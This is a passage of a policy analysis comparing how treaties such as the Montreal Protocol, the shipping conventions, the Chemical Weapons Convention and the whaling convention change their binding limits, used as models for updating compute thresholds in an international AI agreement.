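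The procedure is faster than ratification but still not very fast. WHO's experts met on 20–22 October 2025 to review a synthetic cannabinoid called MDMB-FUBINACA (UNODC, *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling*, 2026), and the Commission listed it the following March. The later stages take longer. The Commission voted in March 2025 to control HHC, a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, and the decision took effect on 6 December (UNODC, 2025). The official announcement, 180 days earlier, would have come in early June, so about a third of the wait passed before the 180-day period began. The two cases suggest that it takes thirteen or fourteen months to get from expert review to a binding rule. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, which is at the low end of published estimates, a compute threshold set on that timetable would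 be more than three times too high on the day it took effect.

Expert review also limits how many listings the system can handle. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) reports that UNODC had recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances by March 2026, and that the Commission added three drugs to the schedules of the two conventions that month. By August the total had passed 1,500, according to UNODC (2026), but WHO's October 2026 meeting was due to give only five new substances a full review. These numbers somewhat overstate the gap, since WHO concentrates on the most harmful and persistent drugs and many of the others may not need international control. Even so, chemists can clearly produce variants faster than a committee can list them by name.

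One remedy is to list whole classes. China controls 412 non-medicinal drugs by name, plus all fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes (a family of strong opioids), according to Xinhua's *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control* (2026). Makers can still switch to another family. UNODC reports that after China controlled nitazenes as a class in July 2025, laboratories detected more orphines, a different group of opioids. An AI annex that listed models by name would have the same problem as a list of individual drugs. An annex that covered every model above a certain amount of training computation would work more like a class ban, and developers would look for gains that the definition missed.

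Drug listings pass easily, which is a reason not to expect too much from copying the procedure. In 2024, 50 governments voted to control the stimulant 3-CMC, none voted against and one abstained (CND Blog, *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties*, 2024). The United States abstained on HHC in 2025 but said it already controlled the drug at home, Marijuana Moment reported. None of the three drugs added in 2026 has a recognised medical use, according to WHO (2026), so a ban deprives few governments of anything they value. Lowering a compute threshold would take something valuable from a few powerful states, and nobody has seen how this procedure would handle a determined objection from one of them.

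### Placing each provision

Drafters can decide where a provision goes by asking how fast it will become outdated, how much a change would cost the party that loses the vote, and whether experts can settle the matter on evidence. Applied to an AI agreement, the test might give these results:

| Provision | How fast it ages | Cost to the loser | Can experts settle it? | Place and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
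| Purpose, exit terms and voting rules | Slowly | High | No | Articles, changed by ratified amendment |
| Method of counting training computation | Quickly | Usually low | Yes | Annex, changed by a small body on expert advice |
| Forms for reporting training runs | Fairly quickly | Low | Mostly | Annex, changed by a small body |
| Whether computation spent on inference counts | Quickly | High | In part | Annex, changed by all parties with the leading states' consent |
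| Compute threshold | Quickly | High for a few states | In part | Annex, changed by all parties with the leading states' consent |

Voting rules have to be in the articles because a majority could otherwise use an easy procedure to give itself more power. The powers of small bodies also need bounds, since by adopting a new counting method they could in effect cut the limit sharply without anyone voting on the number. The treaty could require the full membership to decide on any method that would change existing totals by more than, say, 10%.

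The compute threshold is difficult because it needs to change quickly, which favors an easy amendment rule, but lowering it burdens the leading states, which favors giving them a veto. Drafters could divide the decision between the treaty and an expert panel. An article might require the limit to fall in proportion to improvements in algorithms, which the panel would measure. If the panel found that the same capability needed a quarter of the computation, a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP would drop to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The leading states would agree to the formula once, at ratification, and could not veto each reduction. They would then have a strong reason to contest the measurement instead, and many of the people best able to make it work for the companies that the limit restrains.

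## Tightening limits by a vote that binds every party: the Montreal Protocol

In June 1990, governments meeting in London tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits for every party without asking any of them to ratify the change. The 1987 protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used to put out fires. The protocol calls this kind of change an adjustment. Adjustments can apply only to chemicals already listed in the protocol's annexes, but they are the closest precedent for lowering a compute threshold when some party objects.

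### From expert assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for adjusting limits, which begins with expert advice. Under Article 6, the parties must assess their controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they appoint panels of experts, which must report within a year. Any adjustment must be based on these assessments, but Article 2(9) does not oblige the parties to adopt the experts' recommendations.

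The secretariat sends each proposal to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. A proposal can change how much of a chemical each party may produce or consume, and from what date. It can also change the weights used to add different chemicals together. In 1987, for example, a tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, because CFC-115 does less damage. A country that used 100 tonnes of each had a total of 160. If the parties had raised the second weight to 0.8, the total would have become 180 and the country would have been nearer its limit without using any more gas. The protocol therefore requires the same procedure for changing weights as for changing limits, so that no technical body can effectively tighten a limit by changing the weights.

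At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote "as a last resort". An adjustment then needs two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It binds every party six months after the depositary notifies them of it, unless the decision sets another date. Parties that voted against it cannot opt out. They can leave the protocol, but under the 1987 text a developing country's withdrawal took effect only after a year, so one that gave notice on the day it lost a vote would probably still have spent a few months under the new limit.

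At four of the first five meetings that adopted adjustments, the parties also adopted an ordinary amendment, which needed ratification. Because the same governments used both procedures on the same subject in the same week, the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) allow an unusually clean comparison of the two.

| Meeting | Adjustments bind all parties | Months taken | Amendment binds those that ratified | Months taken |
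|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | No amendment | – |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | 9 | November 1999 | 26 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | 8 | February 2002 | 27 |

The table understates the difference, because an amendment could enter into force with as few as 20 ratifications, and parties that had not ratified it stayed under the old text. Three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had ratified its amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The London adjustments had by then bound every party for more than two years. But the amendments mostly dealt with new chemicals and institutions, which governments may have needed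 longer to consider under any procedure.

Paperwork caused part of the delay. The parties finished their 1997 meeting on 17 September, but the notice that starts the six-month wait, the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), is dated 5 December. A drafter could save those eleven weeks by starting the wait on the date of the decision. Including the six months for circulating the proposal before the meeting, the process took at least fourteen months from proposal to binding limit, about as long as listing a new drug.

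### Who could block an adjustment

The 1987 text originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London Amendment, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and other parties.

Suppose the protocol had 90 parties, made up of 40 industrial countries that used 85% of the chemicals and 50 developing countries. If all 40 industrial countries and 20 developing countries voted for an adjustment, it would pass under the 1987 rule, with the necessary 60 votes and more than enough of the consumption. It would fail under the London rule because 30 of the 50 developing countries opposed it. Suppose instead that three industrial countries that used 55% of the chemicals voted against an adjustment that every other party supported.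 They could block it under the 1987 rule, but it would pass under the London rule by 87 votes to 3.

The 1987 rule therefore protected the heaviest users, however few they were. They could obstruct a change by staying away, since the total included the consumption of absent parties. The London rule protected each group from the other but gave no single country a veto. Developing countries gained the most from it. The protocol's special terms for them applied only to those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, so a test based on consumption gave these countries little weight.

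Computing power could replace consumption in an AI agreement. If one leading state had 55% of it and its rival 25%, the 1987 rule would give the first state a veto and the second none, which the second would surely refuse. The London rule could treat them alike by putting states that have advanced AI developers in one group and the rest in another. But if the first group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With five members, three could outvote the other two. The definition of the group would then matter more than the size of the majority, so negotiators would probably fight over the definition.

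### A cut that takes effect unless the parties stop it

The 1987 text also dealt with parties that might wait in order to keep a weak limit. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989 and cut it by 20% from July 1993. From July 1998 they had to cut it by 50%, "unless the Parties decide otherwise". To cancel the 50% cut, opponents needed two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption. A negotiating draft published by the Ozone Secretariat had set the consumption threshold at half, so the negotiators made the cut harder to cancel.

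This reverses the usual default. In the imaginary AI treaty described earlier, 23 of the 90 parties could hold up a lower limit by not ratifying it. Under the 1987 rule, the lower limit took effect unless its opponents gathered enough votes to stop it. The voting thresholds also favoured stricter limits. Countries with 40% of consumption could keep the 50% cut by voting for it, but that share wouldn't have been enough to block a deeper cut.

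An AI agreement could use the same device by stating that its compute threshold will fall to a tenth of its starting level after three years unless two thirds of the parties, together holding two thirds of the world's AI computing power, decide otherwise. The leading states would have to accept the reduction when they joined, and they might do so more readily if it were some way off. The CFC case does not show how well they would honour it, because the London adjustments replaced the 50% cut with a stricter schedule more than seven years before the cut was due.

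### How the CFC limits tightened

The three versions of the schedule show how far the parties tightened the limits in a little over five years. Each figure is the most an industrial country could consume in a year, as a percentage of its 1986 consumption. Developing countries could comply ten years later.

| From | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
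| July 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| January 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| January 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| January 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The original schedule would have let industrial countries use half as much as before indefinitely. London set an end date of 2000, and Copenhagen brought it forward to 1996.

The London adjustments also removed the 20% cut due in July 1993 and set no replacement until 1995, so for a while their schedule was looser than the original. The Copenhagen adjustments closed most of that gap with a 75% cut in January 1994. Article 2(9) can therefore weaken a limit as well as strengthen it, and drafters who want limits only to tighten would have to add a provision saying so.

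Two details of these texts are worth copying. The London schedule committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" the cuts, which set the date and direction of the next negotiation. When the Copenhagen adjustment brought the end date forward by four years, it also let the parties allow continued production for uses they agreed were essential, an exemption that the London schedule for CFCs had lacked. This probably made the earlier date easier to accept, since governments no longer had to be sure that every use had an alternative. The exemption differs from an ordinary escape clause because the parties grant it together for a particular use. It would transfer imperfectly to AI, because a model that the parties allowed for medical research could still do other things afterwards.

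In later rounds the parties turned to other chemicals:

- In 1995 they lowered a figure in the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.
- In 1997 they adopted a schedule for the pesticide methyl bromide that took industrial countries through cuts of 25%, 50% and 70% to a full phase-out in 2005, with exemptions for critical uses, and gave developing countries until 2015.
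- The 1999 adjustments changed the rules on production that supplied developing countries' basic needs.
- In 2007 they speeded up the phase-out of HCFCs.
- A further adjustment followed in 2018, and it is the last one in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*.

Under the accelerated HCFC schedule, developing countries must stop producing and consuming these gases in 2030, except that until 2040 they may use an average of 2.5% of their baseline each year to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The baseline is the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. Those years were still in the future when the parties agreed the schedule in 2007, so a country could in principle have raised its later allowance by using more HCFCs in 2009 and 2010. An AI agreement that based quotas on future computing power would give states the same incentive to build data centres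 before the baseline was measured.

The parties have not changed the limits recently. They reviewed the 2.5% allowance in July 2025 and kept it without a formal decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), which covers the protocol's annual meeting. They will next meet in Kigali in November 2026 to review implementation, mark an anniversary and decide on funding, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38*, which mentions no new adjustment.

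### Whether the parties ever voted

The official texts don't show whether any adjustment was put to a vote. The 1990 and 1992 texts record that the meeting "decides" to adopt the changes, and the 1997 UN notice records that the parties "adopted" them. None of them mentions a vote, but the wording could be the same whether the parties reached consensus or held a divided vote.

Recently, the parties seem to have decided by consensus. At the 2025 meeting, delegates spent parts of two days on whether a study of the protocol's funding should cover digital tools, until they found a phrase that nobody opposed. They also postponed three decisions. So the parties have probably never used the vote for an adjustment. If they haven't, the rule may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle. But perhaps nobody has proposed an adjustment that a powerful party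 was determined to refuse. If so, the protocol doesn't show whether the procedure works against such a refusal, which is an important gap because that is exactly what drafters of an AI agreement want it for.

### Why governments accepted tighter limits

By the usual measures, the protocol has worked very well. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the global phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. Polar winds and temperatures vary, so longer projections matter more than one mild year. WMO and the UN Environment Programme project that, if current controls continue, ozone will return to its 1980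 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica (Perfil, *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*).

The adjustment procedure is only part of the reason the limits were tightened. Between 1987 and 1990, scientists reported ozone losses about three times as large as they had expected, which made the threat look worse. Several other features of the protocol and the problem it addressed also made tightening easier, and because they were all present together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

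Substitutes probably mattered most. Governments could ban CFCs without giving up refrigerators, because HCFCs and later other gases could do the same job. The history of halons supports this explanation. Industrial countries ended halon production for most purposes in 1994, but airlines still use halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft, because no effective alternative exists. The voting rule and the expert panels are the same for both groups of chemicals, so they can't explain the difference. Careful drafting can't give an AI agreement this advantage. Smaller specialised models might replace large general ones for some purposes, but a developer that wants the most capable system has no substitute for it.

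CFC production was also concentrated. The protocol could enter into force with only eleven ratifications, provided those parties accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Production of advanced AI chips is similarly concentrated for now, but while CFCs never became much easier to make, better algorithms may let more developers build advanced AI with fewer chips.

The expert panels are easier to copy. The protocol has three, which cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is the latest in the science panel's series. Dividing the work lets one group judge how much danger remains while another judges what industry can manage. It also lets the parties compare independent measurements. For emissions of the industrial gas HFC-23, the technology panel adds up reported and estimated amounts, while the science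 panel infers the total from the amount in the air. The results differ by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes, and neither panel can explain why.

A single panel would have missed that gap, and it remains open. A more serious problem emerged in 2018, when unexpected emissions of CFC-11 were discovered years after the ban. The campaign group EIA traced illegal production to China. An AI agreement would have no atmosphere to sample, so the nearest equivalent might be a panel that compared the training runs developers report with the number of chips sold and the electricity used by data centres.

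### Money for some parties and trade bans for outsiders

The London Amendment also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the additional costs of compliance for developing countries. The amendment states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" this money and the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until their meeting has considered the case. Developing countries accepted limits that others could tighten, and in return received money and a collective veto over adjustments.

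The Fund can't explain much about the early CFC cuts, since industrial countries had to make them first and received no money from it. But it helps explain why poorer countries joined and stayed. The parties replenish it every three years, and they provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. EIA estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million, though that figure may be a slip, since it has the same digits as $965 million.

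An AI fund could pay for licensing systems and inspectors in countries that can't afford them. It would do little to persuade the states that stand to lose most from a lower compute threshold, because those states are rich.

Trade measures look more promising. The 1987 text required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later to ban imports of products that contained them. From 1993, it also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, and the London Amendment extended that ban to every party. A non-party was exempt from these bans if it showed that it fully complied with the limits, so the bans were aimed at states that wanted to avoid the rules. Joining late didn't lighten a state's obligations either, since it immediately had to accept those that applied to the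 original parties, though developing countries kept their extra time.

The London Amendment also extended the trade bans to parties that had accepted only some of the controls. For each chemical, "State not party" came to include any state that had not accepted the controls on that chemical. A country that belonged to the protocol but refused an amendment therefore couldn't trade the chemicals covered by that amendment with countries that had accepted it. This is a practical way to handle two versions of a treaty being in force at once. The protocol now has 198 parties, and 197 of them have ratified each of the first four amendments. The trade bans probably contributed to that, though the Fund and the falling price of substitutes would have helped too.

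The parties to an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to any state that rejected the current threshold, but exempt any that let inspectors confirm it was complying anyway. This would put heavy pressure on countries that import their chips and much less on those that can make their own.

### Only what is already on the list

The adjustment procedure's greatest weakness is that it can't add chemicals to the annexes. Article 2(10) requires an amendment for that, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear. It referred to the ordinary amendment procedure but also said that a decision to list a chemical would take effect if two thirds of those voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. Governments were willing to let a vote tighten an existing limit but evidently didn't want a vote to create a new one. They have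 since needed an amendment for every group of chemicals they added, including the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) covered by the Kigali Amendment.

An adjustment can't limit a chemical that the annexes omit. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that civil society groups at the 2026 meeting warned about rising emissions of nitrous oxide and of short-lived chemicals that can also damage the ozone layer. Definitions can leave gaps too. The London Amendment's definition of "production" leaves out any amount of a chemical that a factory uses up in making other chemicals, so limits on production don't cover that amount, even if some of it leaks. Delegates discussed such uses in 2025 but postponed a decision. An AI treaty that limited only training would leave a similar gap for computation spent on running finished models.

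The histories of halons and HCFCs suggest a partial remedy, which is to set at least a mild limit on a substance early so that the parties can tighten it later by adjustment. In 1987 the negotiators listed halons with only a freeze, to start in 1992. Because halons were already listed, the parties could turn the freeze into a phase-out by adjustment, setting the deadline first at 2000 and then at 1994. The London Amendment of 1990 listed HCFCs as "transitional substances", which parties had to report on but not limit, so the parties needed another amendment, at Copenhagen, to limit them.

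As the Montreal Protocol did with halons, an AI agreement could set loose initial limits on inference and on the further training of existing models, even if nobody expects them to restrict anyone at first. The parties could then tighten these limits by the same voting procedure they use for the main threshold. Leading states would see why the clause was there and might resist it, but the initial limits would barely restrict them.

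## Counting silence as consent and letting states opt out

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can bind a country to a change it voted against. Many governments would refuse to join an AI agreement on those terms. The shipping treaties use a milder rule called tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent but lets a large enough group of objectors block a change.

### Why the shipping treaties stopped waiting for ratification

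Governments adopted a Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) in June 1960, and it entered into force in May 1965. According to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*, they meant to keep it current with regular amendments, but amending it proved very slow. The amendments they adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explains that its early conventions usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. Changing a convention therefore normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force. The 1960 convention needed 15 acceptances to enter into force, but once it had 90 parties, an amendment would have needed 60.

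In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included the amendments agreed so far and let technical amendments take effect unless enough parties objected. Under Article VIII, two thirds of the parties voting in IMO's safety committee can adopt a technical amendment. It counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance, so the minimum time from adoption is about 18 months. A party that objects is exempt, and one that only needs more time can postpone the change for a year. Amendments to the convention's articles and first chapter still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

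Adopting this rule required a new treaty, which did not enter into force until 1980. If an AI agreement first required states to ratify amendments, switching to tacit acceptance later could involve the same wait, so the original text needs to include tacit acceptance.

Bélanger and Morin cite 58 amendments to the 1974 convention and 115 to its codes, all made by 2021. That is about four changes a year since 1980, whereas the convention's predecessor could hardly be changed at all. Many of these changes were small and technical, though, and a government has little reason to object to a new specification for lifeboats.

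### How much difference the default makes

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has a similar rule with slightly shorter periods. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) records a typical case. IMO circulated draft amendments to Annex VI, which covers air pollution, on 24 October 2025. They included stricter emission rules for ships in the North-East Atlantic. The committee adopted them at its meeting of 27 April to 1 May 2026. Unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object first, the amendments will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 and take effect on 1 September 2027, 16 months after adoption and just over 22 months after circulation.

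MARPOL also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance for an amendment to an annex. Blocking an amendment takes nearly the same number of parties under either procedure. Annex VI has 111 parties, according to the Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO’s Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Under explicit acceptance, 74 of them have to accept, so 38 can block an amendment by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, 37 can block it, but each has to send an objection.

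That small difference matters because governments often take no position. At the same 2026 meeting, IMO members held a roll-call vote on a resolution about the Strait of Hormuz. It passed by 59 votes to 3, with 32 abstentions and 38 members absent, so more than half of the members listed neither supported nor opposed it. The subject was unusually political for the committee, and governments may pay closer attention to rules that bind their ships. But if a similar share stayed silent about an amendment, it would pass easily if silence counted as consent and fail if it needed explicit acceptance.

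Some of that silence may come from governments that didn't notice. Bélanger and Morin report that some analysts worry that states with few diplomats could be bound without their consent. Many parties to an AI agreement would have no officials who specialise in AI. The secretariat could reduce the risk by requiring every party to confirm receipt of the notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

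### A costly measure with powerful opponents

In April 2025 the committee approved the text of the Net-Zero Framework, a much more ambitious addition to Annex VI. It would limit ships' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, tighten the limits between 2028 and 2035, and charge ships that exceed them. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the plan was to adopt the framework that October and have it take effect through tacit acceptance in late 2027.

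The United States had stayed away from the April meeting, but it came in October to stop the framework. It and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO reports that many members supported the idea, while others insisted on the procedure IMO had used for 50 years. The drafting group included both options in its text, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025).

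The change would have added delay to a framework with fixed dates, including 1 January 2028 for the start of ships' first monitoring year. If ratifications had come in slowly, some of those dates could have passed before the rules were in force, and BIMCO thought that some requirements might then have applied retroactively.

The committee never voted on the question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025). China and India voted to adjourn. Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, as did Greece and Cyprus.

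Adoption would have needed a two-thirds majority. If all 49 opponents of the adjournment and all 21 abstainers had voted for the framework, it would have received 70 of 127 votes, or 55%. This estimate is rough, because some countries that wanted a delay might have voted yes if forced to choose, and some delegations may not have been parties to Annex VI. Still, the framework probably didn't have the votes for adoption, whichever acceptance procedure would have come afterward.

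In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to abandon the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Schandert counted 55 countries that spoke in favour of it at the spring meeting and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it (*IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, 2026). Members set up a working group and planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December.

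Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the vote didn't take place and that the regular committee used the day reserved for it. By then several delegations were arguing that Annex VI couldn't include compulsory payments, although the IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that it could if the parties so decided. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the December meeting instead approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. This text replaces two sets of targets with one that would split in two at a date not yet set, and it lets companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Schuler writes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026)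 that the original framework "technically remains on the table", but its chances look poor.

The dispute has not ended tacit acceptance. The North-East Atlantic rules were originally in the same package as the framework, and once members separated the two, the rules passed under the usual procedure. No vote has replaced that procedure with explicit acceptance, and BIMCO stresses that the adjournment set no precedent. But tacit acceptance only removes an obstacle that comes after adoption, so it could not help the framework, which opponents stopped before it was adopted.

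Tacit acceptance may even have made adoption harder. A government can't easily vote yes and then quietly fail to ratify, so if it doubts a measure, it has to oppose it at the meeting. The decision is also made in a single week, when a powerful state can concentrate its pressure. The Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework. Under explicit acceptance, it would have had more trouble keeping up that pressure on dozens of legislatures over several years, but it might not have needed to, because they could have blocked the framework by doing nothing.

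The United States fought hard against the framework, even though MARPOL lets any party refuse an annex amendment for itself, because an American refusal would have exempted only ships under the American flag, and foreign ships carry most of the country's seaborne trade. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports Washington's complaint that the framework would act as a global carbon tax on shipping and consumers. An opt-out satisfies a state only if its objection is to its own obligations. A state that feared losing access to foreign chips or AI services under a stricter AI limit would have the same reason to try to defeat the limit for everyone.

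The tonnage test is also a problem because states with half of the world's tonnage could object without much support from the states that trade the most. The United States said that its partners included Liberia and Panama, which run two of the world's largest ship registries. A test based on computing power would have the same flaw as the Montreal Protocol's original consumption test, since a state with more than half of the total could defeat any change alone. Drafters who want tacit acceptance to work against a leading state would have to omit that test or set its threshold above the largest party's share.

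### One objection and then a vote

Silence works differently under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its schedules list the chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection, and Article XV sets out a special procedure for changing them. Any party can send a proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the convention, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend accepting or rejecting it.

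If the Council recommends acceptance, the parties have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change is approved without a meeting of the parties. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, where two thirds of those voting can adopt it if attempts at consensus fail. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the official notice, and no party can opt out, even one that objected.

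The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules didn't list. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these chemicals to Schedule 1, which carries the strictest controls. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, made a rival proposal that also covered other chemicals.

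The Council recommended the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019. After an objection, the proposal went to the annual conference, which adopted revised versions of both proposals by consensus on 27 November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the 90 days for objections would have ended in mid-April 2019 and the change could have taken effect that October, a year after the proposal. The objection delayed it by about eight months.

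This looks encouraging for AI, since a powerful state that disputed the whole background to the proposal still ended up under the new rules, but the stakes were low. The convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it, so no party gave up a lawful weapon. The addition mostly affected declarations and inspections, and Novichoks have almost no peaceful use. Russia also got some of the chemicals it had proposed onto the list. The procedure has never been tested on a listing that would close a major industry in a large state.

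The general ban is worth copying in any case. If the articles of an AI agreement prohibited developing any model for certain purposes, such as designing biological weapons, the annexes would only need to list the models that parties had to declare and inspectors could examine. A gap in the list would then weaken inspection without making the dangerous activity legal. A ban based on purpose would help less with a general limit on capability, because the danger there doesn't depend on what the developer intends.

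### What happens to the states that refuse

Treaties differ in how long they give a party to object and in what an objection achieves.

| Rules that can be changed | Time to object | Effect of one objection | Earliest effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, technical rules | One to two years | Exempts the objector | About 18 months after adoption |
| MARPOL, annexes | At least 10 months | Exempts the objector | 16 months after adoption |
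| Chemical weapons schedules | 90 days | Leads to a vote that binds everyone | About 9 months after the Council's recommendation |
| Stockholm Convention, lists of chemicals | One year | Exempts the objector | One year after notice |
| International Health Regulations | 10 months | Exempts the objector | 12 months after notice |
| Whaling convention, catch limits | 90 days, or longer after a first objection | Exempts the objector and gives others more time | 90 days after notice |

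The Stockholm Convention has two opposite defaults. Normally, the listing of a new chemical binds every party that doesn't refuse it within a year. But Article 25(4) lets a state declare, when it joins, that additions will bind it only if it ratifies each one, so its silence counts as refusal. Australia, India and China, whose uneven acceptances the opening section described, all made this declaration.

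The default may not explain the whole difference between these countries and the rest, because states that expected to be selective had the most reason to make the declaration. Some refusals may be deliberate and others mere delay. Either outcome is bad for the treaty, since China and India have very large chemical industries. If an AI agreement offered the same choice at the start, the leading AI states would probably take it, and the tacit acceptance rule would then apply only to the other states.

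WHO's International Health Regulations, which oblige states to prepare for disease outbreaks and report them, are a clearer example. On 1 June 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments that, among other things, created a new alert level called a pandemic emergency. WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they had until 19 July 2025 to refuse. The United States refused on 18 July 2025. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

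The opt-out worked very well in one respect, because the United States, the world's largest economy, rejected the amendments but couldn't delay them for anyone else. It also stayed bound by the older regulations, including the duty to report serious outbreaks, so other countries lost relatively little. The opt-out did not repair the wider relationship between the United States and WHO, because the country had already announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the organization.

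Opting out of one amendment can also delay later ones. A 2022 amendment had cut the time for refusing future amendments from 18 months to 10. Four states rejected it and kept the longer timetable, so the 2024 amendments took effect for them a year later than for everyone else. That delay is harmless in a health treaty, but if a leading AI state had an extra year before each new compute threshold applied, its developers could finish a generation of models under the old threshold.

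### The whaling moratorium

Whaling provides a longer record of what states do after they object. The 1946 whaling convention sets catch limits in a schedule that three quarters of the members voting can change. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the members' decision-making body, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, which exempted them from the new limits.

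Under an unusual rule in the convention, once one government objects, the change doesn't take effect for anyone for another 90 days, and the others can use that time to object too. This protects a whaling country from having to stop while its competitor continues. It also makes a chain of objections more likely, since each one gives the remaining governments a reason and an opportunity to follow.

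Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan did so in stages by 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and has remained a member while setting its own catch limits.

Without an objection to rely on, Japan continued hunting under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows each government to issue to its own whalers. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify as scientific research. In 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

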